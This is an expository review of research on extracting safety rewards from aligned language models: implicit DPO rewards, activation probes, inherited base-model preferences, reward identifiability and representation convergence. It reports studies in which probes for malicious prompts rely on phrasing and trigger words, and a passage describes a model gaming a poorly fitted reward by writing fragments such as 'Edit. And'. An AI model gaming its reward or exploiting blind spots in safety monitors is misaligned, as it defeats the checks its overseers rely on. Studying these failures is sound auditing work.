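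A second run, trained on 1,000 pairs of mathematical solutions, gives cleaner evidence. Both rewards reached 97% on held-out pairs from the same collection. On another mathematics collection, the explicit reward scored 98.8% and the implicit reward 51.5%, which is about chance. On chat pairs, both scored slightly below chance, so the implicit reward's matching the explicit one there meant little. On code, however, the implicit reward did better, scoring 74.0% to the explicit reward's 60.4%.

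The code results are hard to explain if implicit rewards learn only wording, since phrases picked up from chat or mathematics shouldn't help much with ranking programs. Razin and colleagues do not settle the reason for these results, but they did rule out some explanations for the general weakness of implicit rewards. One was that the model has to generate good answers as well as judge them. On a puzzle about routes through a graph, an implicit reward judged 99.3% of test pairs correctly even though its model never produced a valid route. Removing the base model from the log-ratio also didn't close the gap for the one Llama model they tried, so the base model's probabilities are probably not the cause.

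Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, had already reported a gap of this kind. They trained explicit and implicit rewards on each of three preference data sets, using Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B, and tested them on held-out pairs and on five other data sets. The explicit reward was more accurate in 52% of the comparisons on familiar data and in over 90% on unfamiliar data. The margins were modest, with the implicit reward 3 points lower on average and 7 points lower at most. Both rewards lost much more accuracy than that when tested on unfamiliar data. For Gemma-2B trained on user votes from Chatbot Arena, the explicit reward fell from 75.3% to 62.2% and the implicit reward from 74.6% to 59.2%.

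Lin and colleagues also scored the Gemma-2B rewards on the safety part of RewardBench, a public test for reward models:

| Training data | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful and Harmless | 74.1% | 68.2% |
| UltraFeedback | 52.4% | 50.5% |
| Chatbot Arena | 37.7% | 33.3% |

The explicit reward scored 2 to 6 points higher than the implicit reward each time, but the choice of training data changed the implicit reward's score by 35 points. After training on Arena votes, both rewards rated the unsafe response higher more often than not, probably because people who vote on chat answers tend to prefer help to refusals.

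The two papers report different results on new subjects. Lin and colleagues found that the implicit reward did worse than an explicit reward model when they changed only the prompts, from Reddit posts to news articles. Razin and colleagues found no such disadvantage when they moved from chat to mathematics and code. Both groups fitted the implicit reward directly to preference pairs, as DPO does, so their findings apply most clearly to source models trained with DPO. A model trained with reinforcement learning learns from scores on its own varied responses, so its log-ratio may depend less on particular words.

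### Probes that learned the format

A linear score on activations could avoid implicit rewards' dependence on tokens, but such scores can also fail badly. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found this with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's frozen activations. The probes sorted prompts into malicious and benign, using last-layer activations at the last token of the prompt, in seven models of 4 to 72 billion parameters. Every probe was more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the training data sets.

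Wang and colleagues report that probe accuracy fell by 15 to 99 points on new data. In their detailed results, it fell by 4 to 21 points on a new set of benign prompts and by 56 to 99 points on two new sets of malicious ones. One probe on the 70-billion-parameter Llama model recognised only 0.4% of the malicious prompts in AdvBench. The probes classified almost all unfamiliar prompts as benign. Some of the drop could be due to a badly placed cut-off, since malicious prompts might still have scored higher than benign ones, and a reward only has to rank prompts correctly.

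Wang and colleagues used several controls to find the cause of the failure. They first trained a naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, on the same familiar data. Its accuracy was 84% to 100%, mostly above 95%, so a classifier can be nearly perfect on these data without understanding harm.

Next, GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of malicious prompts with harmless content but kept the grammar, so a request about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still classed most of these prompts as malicious, with accuracy between 8% and 37%. When GPT-4o rephrased the same prompts to remove the instruction pattern, accuracy rose again to between 83% and 100%. The prompts were harmless both before and after the rephrasing, so the probes must have been responding to the phrasing.

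The probes also responded to single words. They raised false alarms 40% to 80% of the time on safe questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

These controls are convincing about the cue, but the training data made the cue unusually easy to find. The malicious and benign prompts came from different data sets, each with its own format, so a probe could do well by detecting which data set a prompt came from. Deng and colleagues removed that shortcut by taking their safe and unsafe responses from a single data set. A safety reward also compares responses to the same prompt, so the prompt's format can't separate them, though differences in the responses' own format can still distort the reward.

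The failure also had little to do with safety training. Probes detected 33% to 47% of AdvBench on base models and 34% to 43% on instruction-tuned versions. Even probes on the first layer, which reflects little more than the tokens, reached 94% to 98% on data similar to their training data.

### Preferences inherited from the base model

Testing whether the weights matter requires holding the data fixed and changing the network. Christian and colleagues did this for explicit reward models, using a method from *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers. They pose a question that calls for a one-word answer, try every token in the vocabulary as the answer, and rank the tokens by reward. When the question was about the greatest thing ever, variants of "Love" scored highest with a Gemma-based reward model, while variants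 of "Freedom" scored highest with a Llama-based one from the same developer, trained on the same preference data.

Christian and colleagues measured this difference with word lists compiled by psychologists. One list covers agency, meaning individual goals (success, ability), and the other covers communion, meaning relationships (family, friendship). Across ten leading reward models and 54 prompts, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed for questions about the worst thing ever. The same split appeared in the probabilities of the instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models and the pretrained models behind them.

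The ten reward models differed in more than their base, so Christian and colleagues trained their own. They started from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and used identical preference data and settings. With 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two models narrowed only during roughly the first third of training. In further runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs, the gap shrank with more data, but mitigating it took about 100,000 pairs. Qwen-based reward models still differed from both others after 100,000 pairs. Two reward models from another group showed a clear gap after more than 630,000 pairs, although their training method is designed to preserve the base's ability to write text and may have preserved its preferences too.

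This is direct evidence of a source-specific part, and it weakens the argument that the log-ratio divides the base out. The reward R that trained the aligned model usually came from a separate reward model built on its own base, and anything R inherited from that base stays in R. The lax and cautious models in the earlier example gave the same 4.33 because they shared one R. If each developer had built a reward model on its own base, the log-ratios could have differed, and each would have been a correct measure of its own model's R.

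It is unclear how much of this applies to safety. Two reward models can disagree about whether love is greater than freedom and still agree that a refusal is better than a recipe for poison. Christian and colleagues themselves write that RLHF deals effectively with harmful content. Preference data probably contain many examples of harmful answers losing and very few that bear on love and freedom, so the base model has more influence on the reward model's answer to the latter. The experiments also used mostly one-word answers, and as far as these papers show, nobody has repeated the controlled training with a safety test instead of the word lists.

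### Which kind of overfitting each result shows

Most of these failures come from surface cues. The implicit rewards that collapsed on paraphrases and on the second mathematics collection depended on particular tokens, and the probes depended on instruction patterns and trigger words. The fall from 99% on training pairs to 64.6% on new chat pairs probably includes some overfitting to individual samples. The results of Lin and colleagues are harder to classify because most of their tests changed the prompts and the responses together.

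Surface cues make a reward less general, but they don't tie it to its source. The implicit rewards did badly on paraphrases in all the models Razin and colleagues tested, and the probes failed in three model families, both before and after alignment. Of these results, only the inherited preferences are direct evidence that a reward changes with the weights. Sampled outputs might also carry hidden signals from the source's weights. Detecting either effect in a safety reward would require a control, such as a second source trained on the same data.

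### Whether better data or a better reader would help

Someone who thinks extracted rewards are mostly general can reply that each of these faults can be fixed. Fitting a linear score to activations, instead of using the log-ratio directly, could fix the dependence on wording. Razin and colleagues tested this approach with frozen models. A linear score fitted to the activations of the original answers also ranked every paraphrased pair correctly when the activations came from an instruction-tuned model, and about 97% of them when they came from a base model. So a researcher could use the log-ratio to rank responses in the source's usual wording, and then fit a linear score to those rankings.

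Probes that learn the format need better data. Fitting a probe with benign examples that include the innocent rewrites that exposed the fault could stop it from relying on the instruction pattern. Asking the model directly might also help. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models whether prompts were harmful, the models answered correctly 96.5% to 100% of the time, on some of the same data where the probes had failed. Razin and colleagues tested a trained reward whose score is the model's probability of answering "Yes" when asked whether a response is correct. It reached 91.8% on the mathematics collection where the implicit reward scored 51.5%.

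However, a reader that can already tell safe from unsafe may supply the judgment itself. The score would then be accurate and might well be general, but it would reveal little about the reward the source model was trained on. The same doubt applies to the toxicity scores of Joselowitz and colleagues.

More preference data would narrow the gap between readers, but inherited preferences are harder for an outsider to remove, because an outsider can't retrain the reward model that shaped the source. The best available option is probably to extract rewards from several sources with different base models and keep the part they share. That would remove preferences specific to Gemma or Llama, but it would keep any that all the base models learned from similar pretraining text.

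## The case that behaviour alone cannot decide the question

Many different rewards lead to exactly the same behaviour, so even perfect knowledge of an aligned model's behaviour can't show which of them the developers used. On the third view, both sides so far are therefore wrong to assume that the model has one safety reward, which an extraction either finds or misses. On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether "the" reward of a model is general until someone says what they want to use it for.

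The problem is as old as inverse reinforcement learning. Ng and Russell (2000) considered an agent that has finitely many states and actions and always takes the best action, and they assumed that its reward depends only on its state. Even in this simple case, many rewards fit the agent's behaviour. A reward that is the same in every state fits any behaviour, because it makes every action equally good. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) recounts that Ng and Russell first worked out all the rewards that fit, then picked the one that most separated the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) from the alternatives. This choice was a convention, since the other rewards fitted the behaviour equally well.

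A reward is identifiable if the available data could single it out from all other rewards. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) ask in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* which rewards would produce the same data, and which would give the same result in the intended use. If all rewards that produce the same data also give the same result, the ambiguity is harmless for that use.

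For example, they prove that if an agent takes all the best actions and no others, its behaviour determines its reward up to changes that keep the same actions best. That is enough to train a second agent for the same environment. But it doesn't determine how the remaining actions rank against each other, and a safety auditor may well want to know which of two bad answers is worse.

### What a single exchange reveals

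Language models choose their answers at random, which helps in inferring the reward because the probabilities carry information about the answers that aren't best. Cao and colleagues study agents that receive a bonus for randomness on top of their reward. Choosing an action with probability p earns a bonus of −λ log p, where λ is a positive constant. They prove that for any policy that gives every action some probability, and any function v that assigns a number to each state, exactly one reward makes the policy optimal and makes v the agent's expected total of reward and bonus. Since v can be any function, the policy alone doesn't determine the reward.

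In a single exchange, the state is the prompt x, the action is the whole response y, and nothing follows. Safety training penalises drift from the base model and has no bonus for randomness, but the two are closely related. The penalty −β log(A/B) equals a randomness bonus of −β log A plus an extra reward of β log B. So the theorem applies to the sum of the safety reward and that extra term:

R(x, y) + β log B(y | x) = β log A(y | x) + v(x).

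A researcher who knows A, B and β can solve this for R up to v(x), an amount that depends only on the prompt. The result is the earlier extraction formula with v(x) in place of β log Z(x).

If β is unknown, so is the size of the differences between rewards. The models in the earlier example fit a β of 1 and a difference of 4.33 between refusing and complying, but they fit a β of 0.1 and a difference of 0.433 just as well. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, people prefer the refusal 98.7% of the time with the first difference and 60.7% with the second. If someone then adds a helpfulness reward of 1 for complying, refusing still has the higher total reward in the first case, but complying does in the second.

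An unknown base does more damage, because then only the sum on the left-hand side is known. The lax model in the example refuses with probability 0.95 after training. With β at 1, all of these explanations fit:

| Base model's probability of refusing | Reward for refusing minus reward for complying |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 4.33 |
| 0.50 | 2.94 |
| 0.95 | 0 |
| 0.99 | −1.65 |

In the last row, training rewarded compliance, and the model refuses only because its base refused even more. Someone who can query only the aligned model can't rule this out without knowing something about the base, however many answers they collect.

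Even when both models are available, a sample of responses may be too small to show how the reward ranks rare ones. Suppose an aligned model answers a question about poison vaguely once in 100,000 attempts and gives an exact recipe once in ten million. If its base model gave both answers equally often, the vague answer's reward is higher by 4.6β, a larger gap than the one between refusing and complying in the example. But a sample of 10,000 responses has about a 90% chance of containing neither answer. A reward that ranks the recipe above the vague answer would fit such a sample as well as one that ranks them correctly.

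*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) measures this by how much the agent's policy changes when the reward changes slightly. The less the policy changes, the more demonstrations are needed. In a single exchange, a small change in one answer's reward changes that answer's probability, p, in proportion to p(1 − p). By this measure, learning the reward of the recipe takes about 475,000 times as many demonstrations as learning the reward of a refusal that occurs 95% of the time.

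Reading the probabilities directly avoids the sampling problem, but the log-ratio this gives for a response is weak evidence about the reward if the model never wrote that response during training. In reinforcement learning, the reward model scores only the responses that the model writes during training. If the model never wrote the recipe, the reward model never scored it, and the recipe's probability changed only as a side effect of updates on other responses.

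### Freedom between tokens

Some methods score each token as the model writes it, which leaves far more room for different rewards. The state is now the prompt plus the text so far. Take any function Φ of the state, known as a potential, that is zero once the response is finished. To each token's reward, add

Φ(text after the token) − Φ(text before the token).

Potential-based shaping adds Φ(next state) − Φ(current state) to each token's reward, where Φ is a function of the text so far and is zero once the response ends. (If later rewards count for less, the first term is multiplied by a discount factor.) Over a whole response, the additions sum to −Φ(prompt), which is the same for every response to that prompt. So shaping changes the reward of individual tokens without changing which responses are better, or by how much.

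Here is an invented refusal with a total reward of 3. The potential is 0 before the first token.

| Token | Potential after it | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| cannot | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| help | 0 | 3 | −2 |
| Total | | 3 | 3 |

The original reward gives credit only for the finished refusal, while the shaped one gives the most credit for "cannot" and penalises "help". Ideal training on either would produce the same model, so a researcher who highlights the words with the highest extracted reward may be showing an arbitrary choice of potential.

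Cao and colleagues' theorem leaves one free number for every state. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and answers two tokens long, that makes 50,001 free numbers per prompt, one for the prompt itself and one for each possible first token. The theorem also shows that the log-ratio of a single token is the token's reward plus the change in the expected score from that point on, so a token can have a high log-ratio just because it makes a well-rewarded ending more likely.

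Assuming that the reward rule stays the same throughout the response does not remove this freedom. Cao and colleagues prove that the assumption can work when the process has a fixed length, but only if the agent can reach every state, including its starting point, in the same number of steps. For text, the starting point is the prompt alone, and the model never returns to it because each token makes the text longer. Adding a constant to all the rewards at the starting point therefore doesn't affect any choice, so the constant stays unknown. The assumption doesn't restrict the rewards at later states either, because each partial text can occur at only one point in a response. All the shaping described above is therefore still possible.

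This objection doesn't apply when only whole responses are scored, as with the toxicity scores of Joselowitz and colleagues and the network of Beigi and colleagues.

### What a second environment would add

In robotics, the usual remedy is to watch agents with the same reward in two environments. Cao and colleagues' second theorem shows that this identifies the reward up to a single constant if the environments differ enough. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates this requirement in terms of shaping. Identification fails if shaping the true reward with one potential in the first environment and another in the second can produce the same new reward.

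Two aligned language models share the same environment. The environment is the rule for what follows an action, and for text the rule is always to add the new token to the end. Any potential therefore has the same effect for both models, and the condition fails. It also fails for single exchanges, where nothing follows the response. A second aligned model with its own base is valuable because it can show whether the two models share a reward, but it doesn't reduce the set of rewards that fit.

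The environment can differ when a model uses tools or talks to people, since tools and people respond in different ways. Skalse and colleagues consider rewards that can depend on what happens next. They prove that if the data leave open how such a reward is spread over the possible outcomes, what someone learns in one environment barely constrains the reward wherever a second environment responds differently.

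Even two suitable environments may not be enough in practice. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) call a reward ε-transferable to a set of environments if an agent trained on it loses at most ε of the true objective in each of them. Their example has two states, with a true reward of 0 in the first and 1 in the second. In one environment, the agent's actions do not affect which state comes next, so its behaviour fits any reward that depends only on the state. In the other, the actions have a very slight effect.

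These two environments satisfy the exact condition for identification, which comes from earlier work on learning from several experts. But the true reward with its sign reversed also fits both agents almost perfectly. In a third environment, where the actions matter a lot, an agent trained on the reversed reward has a loss of about 4.81, where zero would mean perfect transfer.

A safety reward could fail in the same way. If a source model refuses every harmful request in the data, its behaviour barely depends on how the reward ranks one harmful answer against another. A reward that reversed this ranking would fit the behaviour almost as well, and it would do damage only in a model that sometimes complies.

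Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that two agents in sufficiently different environments are enough for transfer to any environment, and that one agent is enough for transfer to environments close to its own. How different or close the environments must be depends on the angles between the sets of shaping changes they allow. Villin and colleagues add a method for choosing the most informative environments, and it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the methods they compared it with.

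Most of the conditions behind these theorems are doubtful for language models:

| Condition | Does it hold for language models? |
|---|---|
| Training reached the exact optimum | No, it stops after a limited number of steps |
| The observer knows the probability of every action | Only with access to token probabilities |
| The observer knows β and the base | For some open models |
| Every action has some probability | Yes, unless the sampler cuts off rare tokens |
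| The agent visits every state at some minimum rate | No, a model almost never writes most possible texts |
| The environments respond differently to actions | Not in a single exchange, possibly with tools or users |

The first failure may be tolerable, because Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, as well as Villin and colleagues, extend their results to imperfect agents by adding an error term for how far the agent is from the optimum. Failing to visit most states is more serious, because the unvisited states include most of the harmful text that a safety reward should score.

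### Sixty rewards from one training run

Joselowitz and colleagues looked for this ambiguity in their toxicity experiments. They fitted a reward to the 70-million-parameter model for 60 epochs (rounds of fitting) and kept the version from each epoch. Eight of these rewards had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) above 0.80, so they classified sentences as toxic or non-toxic about as well as each other. But they assigned scores of quite different sizes. Some gave toxic sentences large penalties, while others gave non-toxic sentences large bonuses. Among the rewards fitted to text from badly trained models, seven shared an F1 of 0.69 and also assigned scores of different sizes.

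The 60 rewards are successive stages of one fit, so they are far from independent. The loss, as the paper states it, keeps falling as the gap between toxic and non-toxic scores grows, so it does not fix the scale of the reward, which may just depend on when the fitting stops. A difference in scale also need not matter. If one reward is twice another plus a constant, the two rank every pair of sentences the same way. Two rewards with equal accuracy that rank the same new sentences in opposite orders would be stronger evidence of harmful ambiguity.

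Joselowitz and colleagues see the variety of rewards as a strength, because each could represent a different human preference and a developer could choose among them. That seems too generous, since the differences came from how long the fitting ran, not from anyone's preferences.

### A distribution over rewards

Another response to ambiguity is to report every plausible reward and how plausible each one is. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) do this in *The Alignment Auditor* using Bayesian inference, which updates a prior distribution with data to give a posterior distribution. Several of them also worked on the toxicity study.

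Their reward is a weighted sum of a response's features, which are a frozen reader's activations averaged over the response's tokens. Each weight has a normal prior centred on zero, with the same variance for all weights. For each prompt, they take one continuation from the aligned model and one from its baseline, and treat the aligned model's as preferred. The likelihood is the Bradley–Terry formula with a fixed scale.

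The best-fitting reward estimates the log-ratio from the models' own outputs, for the same reason that Beigi and colleagues' network does. Bou and colleagues can't calculate the posterior exactly, so they approximate it with a separate normal distribution for each weight.

The method was tested on seven models from the Pythia, SmolLM and Llama families, with 70 million to 8 billion parameters. The aligned versions were trained by reinforcement learning against a toxicity classifier. The table gives the results for the two Llama models. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen non-toxic text scores higher than a randomly chosen toxic one.

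| | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs ranked correctly | 75.2% | 77.3% |
| AUROC for single texts | 0.832 | 0.916 |
| Log-determinant of the posterior | −897 | −1285 |

On a separate task, where the known reward measured helpfulness, the method ranked 72.5% and 72.9% of pairs correctly.

The accuracy on pairs is hard to interpret. On a set of high-risk prompts, the baselines produced toxic text only 12% to 26% of the time. If the fitting pairs were similar, most of them contained no toxic response. A score that detected only outright toxicity would do no better than chance on those pairs and would reach about 63% overall at best. The rest of the accuracy would have to come from milder differences in toxicity or from unrelated changes in the aligned model's style, which could be specific to that model.

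#### How far the posterior shrank

The log-determinant measures the volume of plausible weights on a logarithmic scale, so a lower value means less ambiguity. Bou and colleagues split the pairs into five rounds and used the posterior from each round as the prior for the next. For Llama-3.2-1B, the log-determinant fell in every round and ended at −897, compared with −196 for a single round of fitting. Accuracy on the pairs was almost the same (75.2% and 76.0%). They conclude that the rounds reduced ambiguity, although accuracy alone would not have shown this.

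It is unclear how much of this reduction is real. With exact Bayesian inference, five rounds give the same posterior as one round on all the pairs. If the single round used all the pairs, the extra narrowing came from the approximation. If it used a fifth of them, the narrowing is what more data would produce.

The log-determinant is also a sum over all the weights, so it depends on how many there are. Llama-3.2-1B has 2,048 activations per token, which would make the typical variance per weight about 0.65 after five rounds and 0.91 after the single round. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096, which would make it about 0.73. The larger model's posterior has the lower log-determinant, as Bou and colleagues emphasise, but each of its weights may be slightly less certain than the smaller model's after five rounds.

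#### Planted cues and retraining

A useful audit should also detect when a reward depends on surface cues. Bou and colleagues planted irrelevant keywords in some of the prompts and tried to identify the affected responses from the uncertainty of the reward. This gave an AUC of 0.86 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance. The average reward gave an AUC of 0.63 to 0.70, and a toxicity classifier applied to the text gave only 0.55 to 0.58.

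The uncertainty measures how unusual the text is, not whether the reward has learned a cue in it. In a model of this kind, the variance of a response's reward is a weighted sum of its squared features, so it grows with the response's distance from the average training response. Bou and colleagues report a correlation of 0.989 between the variance and a standard measure of that distance, most of which probably follows from the formula. A planted keyword raises the variance because the fitting data didn't contain it. An apology that appears in most of the safe responses wouldn't be unusual, so the reward could depend on it heavily and still have low variance.

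In the final test, the baseline Llama-3.2-1B was trained on the posterior's average reward. With the reward from the first round, the model learned to avoid toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And", and it ended up more toxic than with the later rewards. With the rewards from rounds two to five, it wrote fluent text, and across five runs its toxicity fell about as much as under the true reward. This is good evidence that a poorly determined reward can do harm once a model optimises it. Some of the improvement may reflect accuracy, which also rose over the rounds.

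Even a very narrow posterior would not show that the reward is general. It assigns probability only to weighted sums of one reader's features, and its data come from one aligned model and one baseline. With unlimited pairs, it would converge on the weighted sum that best distinguishes those two models, and that sum would also reward any habits of style the aligned model had picked up. The retraining started from the same baseline, so it would reward those habits too. Bou and colleagues acknowledge that the linear score and frozen features are restrictive, and that weak features can hide the structure of the task.

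### When the ambiguity is harmless

The third view is right that a model's behaviour never determines a unique reward, but much of the ambiguity has no practical effect. Whether it matters depends on the use:

| Use of the extracted reward | Unknown prompt-only amount | Unknown scale |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking answers to the same prompt | Harmless | Harmless |
| Training another model on it alone | Harmless | Changes how strongly it affects the model |
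| Adding it to a helpfulness reward | Harmless | Can change which answer wins |
| Flagging answers with one cut-off for all prompts | Can change which answers it flags | Requires a new cut-off |

A general reward only has to rank responses correctly, so the first row matters most, and neither kind of ambiguity affects that row. Even a perfect measure of safety would be unidentifiable in the strict sense, because it would fit the same behaviour if a different constant were added for each prompt. So non-identifiability alone doesn't show that an extracted reward has overfitted.

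The ambiguity is a problem if rewards that fit the data equally well rank new answers differently. This can easily happen when the base model is unknown or the source model almost never gives the answers in question. A critic can then reasonably say that the data don't support any ranking of those answers, and that the extracted ranking reflects the method's defaults. But the critic should be able to produce two rewards that fit the data and rank the same new answers differently. More data on those answers, for example from prompts that make the source model comply more often, might then decide between the two rewards.

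Completely solving the identification problem would still not show whether the reward is general. Even if a researcher knew exactly how one developer's reward ranks every possible answer, the ranking might reflect that developer's preference for short refusals or its unusually strict view of medical questions. Another developer's reward, identified just as exactly, could rank the same answers differently.

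## Whether separately trained networks come to represent things alike

A reward fitted to a network's activations is a list of weights, one for each activation. These weights cannot be used directly in another network, because its activations differ in number and in what each one tracks. If the two networks have no structure in common, there is no reason to expect the reward to work in the second, and the view that rewards are specific to their source model is right for this method of extraction. If both networks arrange texts in much the same way, it should be possible to translate the reward from one to the other.

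Write h_A and h_B for the activations of networks A and B on the same prompt and response, and w for the weights of a score fitted on A. Suppose a matrix M and a fixed list of numbers b predict A's activations from B's, so that h_A ≈ M h_B + b. Then

w · h_A ≈ (Mᵀw) · h_B + w · b,

where Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns swapped. The last term is the same for every response, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The weights Mᵀw therefore rank responses on B as w ranked them on A, provided that the prediction is accurate in the direction the score uses. The log-ratio needs no such translation, because it uses only probabilities.

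### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different data, for different objectives or from different kinds of input. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. They compare images and texts to those shadows, and claim that large networks learn to represent the reality that produces them.

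In a comparison of 78 vision models, the ones that did well on many benchmark tasks largely agreed about which photographs are alike, while the weak ones varied more. Huh and colleagues also compared language models with vision models, using Wikipedia images and their captions. The better a language model predicted text, the more its arrangement of the captions resembled a vision model's arrangement of the images.

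They offer several reasons to expect this. A network that must do many tasks has fewer workable representations to choose from, a larger network is more likely to find the best one, and training favours simple solutions. They also prove convergence in an idealised case. A network that learns to tell events that occur together from random pairs ends up with

f(a) · f(b) = log( P(a and b together) / (P(a) × P(b)) ) + a constant,

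where f(a) is its representation of event a. The right-hand side describes the world and not the network. If images and texts each recorded every event without loss, networks trained on either would end up with the same dot products. Their representations would then differ only by a rotation or reflection and a shift, and any linear score would carry over perfectly.

Real images and texts lose information. Huh and colleagues concede that no image conveys a sentence like "I believe in the freedom of speech", and much of what makes an answer harmful is abstract in the same way. This is less of an obstacle to convergence between two language models, since both learn from text. Huh and colleagues also expect convergence only in systems that do many tasks, because a narrow system can rely on shortcuts. Pretraining fits that description better than safety training does. So even if the hypothesis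 is true, it supports a shared reader more than a shared reward, because two networks could represent the same distinctions even if their developers rewarded different ones.

### Shared neighbours and global similarity

Most of the dispute turns on how to measure likeness. One kind of measure looks at nearest neighbours. For each item in a test set, one lists the k items closest to it in each network and counts how many appear on both lists. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is

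the average over items of (number of shared neighbours) / k.

The other kind of measure compares the whole arrangement. To compute linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), one subtracts each network's average activations, takes the dot product of every pair of items in each network, and treats the two tables of dot products as long lists. CKA is the cosine of the angle between these lists. It is 1 if one table is a multiple of the other, and rotating a network's activations or scaling them all equally doesn't change it.

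In an invented example, two networks each place five prompts on a line:

| Prompt | Position in A | Position in B | Nearest in A | Nearest in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to make a poison | 0 | 3 | Bomb | Bomb |
| How to build a bomb | 1 | 2 | Poison | Poison |
| How to kill a Python process | 3 | 0 | Bomb | Bomb |
| How to bake bread | 7 | 7 | Pasta | Pasta |
| How to cook pasta | 8 | 8 | Bread | Bread |

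With k at 1, every prompt has the same neighbour in both networks, so the score is 1. With k at 2, the first three prompts have the same two neighbours in both networks. Bread and pasta each have only one neighbour in common across the networks, because their second neighbour is the Python question in A and the poison question in B. The score is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 5 = 0.8. CKA is lower, at 0.65. For points on a line, CKA is the squared correlation between their positions in the two networks.

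If the position in A is used as a safety score, a cut-off at 2 separates the two harmful prompts from the three harmless ones. No cut-off works in B, where the harmful prompts lie between the Python question and the recipes. The best linear prediction of A's positions from B's gives the Python question the lowest score, so the translated score would rank it as the most dangerous prompt. Identical nearest neighbours therefore don't guarantee that a safety score will transfer. It may well transfer in practice, because real activations have thousands of dimensions, which gives a linear map much more freedom to fit.

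The scores for real language and vision models are far lower. The highest that Huh and colleagues found was 0.16, or about 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten. Chance would give about 0.01 with their 1,024 image-caption pairs. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 means strong alignment plus noise or mostly disagreement.

### How size inflates similarity

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found two ways that larger networks can look more alike without being more alike.

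The first is width, the number of activations per layer. In a very wide layer, unrelated items have dot products close to zero, and each item's dot product with itself is large. Any two tables of these dot products are therefore large on the diagonal and small elsewhere, so CKA is well above zero even for random numbers. This chance level grows roughly with the number of activations divided by the number of test items. For nearest-neighbour overlap, the chance level is k/(n − 1) whatever the width, where k is the number of neighbours compared for each item and n is the number of items.

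Deeper networks make the problem worse because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Networks with 24 and 32 layers have 768 pairs to compare, and the best match that arises by chance tends to be higher when there are more pairs.

Their correction shuffles the captions, so that each image is paired with a random one, and repeats the whole calculation, including the search for the best pair of layers. Hundreds of shuffles show what scores arise when there is no relationship. If τ is the score that only 5% of them exceed, the calibrated score is

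(observed score − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if the observed score is below τ.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of a language model and a vision model. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, and the correlation for Procrustes distance, another global measure, from 0.89 to 0.39. The correlation for nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that uses only short distances showed no agreement after calibration, so the networks matched in which items are neighbours but not in how far apart those items are.

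Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods. This is weaker than the Platonic hypothesis, because networks that arranged their representations identically would also have identical neighbourhoods.

Networks that share neighbourhoods tend to group safety-related prompts in similar ways. For example, if questions about poison sit near questions about bombs in one network, they probably do in another. A score that gave each new prompt the average rating of its nearest labelled examples would therefore carry over fairly well, as long as both networks processed the same examples. A linear score also depends on how the groups are positioned relative to one another, and we can learn little about that from nearest neighbours.

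### Whether anything global converges

In September, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) replied in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that the comparison changed two things at once. Nearest-neighbour comparisons are local and ignore exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. To separate the two, they needed a measure that is global but ignores exact distances.

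You et al. compared networks using the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items. A tree on n items has n − 1 links, and the score is the share of those links that appear in both networks' trees. After calibration, all 204 model pairs shared more links than chance would explain, and the overlap generally grew with model size. You et al. conclude that relational structure converges globally as well.

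They then reduced the weight of each shared neighbour or link according to how much its length differed between the networks. At the mildest setting, where a 10% difference in length gives a weight of 0.91, the scores kept about 85% of their value. At a stricter setting, where the same difference gives a weight of 0.39, they kept 35% to 39%. At the next setting, where the weight is almost zero, they kept under 6%. A linear score can be high even when distances don't match this closely, because a linear map can stretch some directions and shrink others.

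Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) answered both papers in October in *From Plato to Aristotle*. They prove that a minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour if no two distances are equal. In the example of the five prompts, the trees share three of their four links, all of them nearest-neighbour links, for an overlap of 0.75. The fourth link, which would have revealed the problem with the safety score, joins the recipes to the other prompts through the Python question in A and the poison question in B.

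In real models, nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the shared links. The other links still matched more often than chance in at least 93% of pairs, but Shi and colleagues couldn't establish that this agreement grows with size. So the models share some structure beyond the neighbourhoods, though much less than the overlap of whole trees suggests.

They object to the Aristotelian paper's calibration. Chance-level CKA depends on a layer's effective dimension, roughly the number of directions that carry its variation. With 1,024 items, two layers of effective dimension 100 have an average chance CKA of about 0.10, and two of effective dimension 300 have about 0.29. When researchers calibrate the best match over all layers, the layers with the highest chance level determine the threshold, and these may not be the layers that match best.

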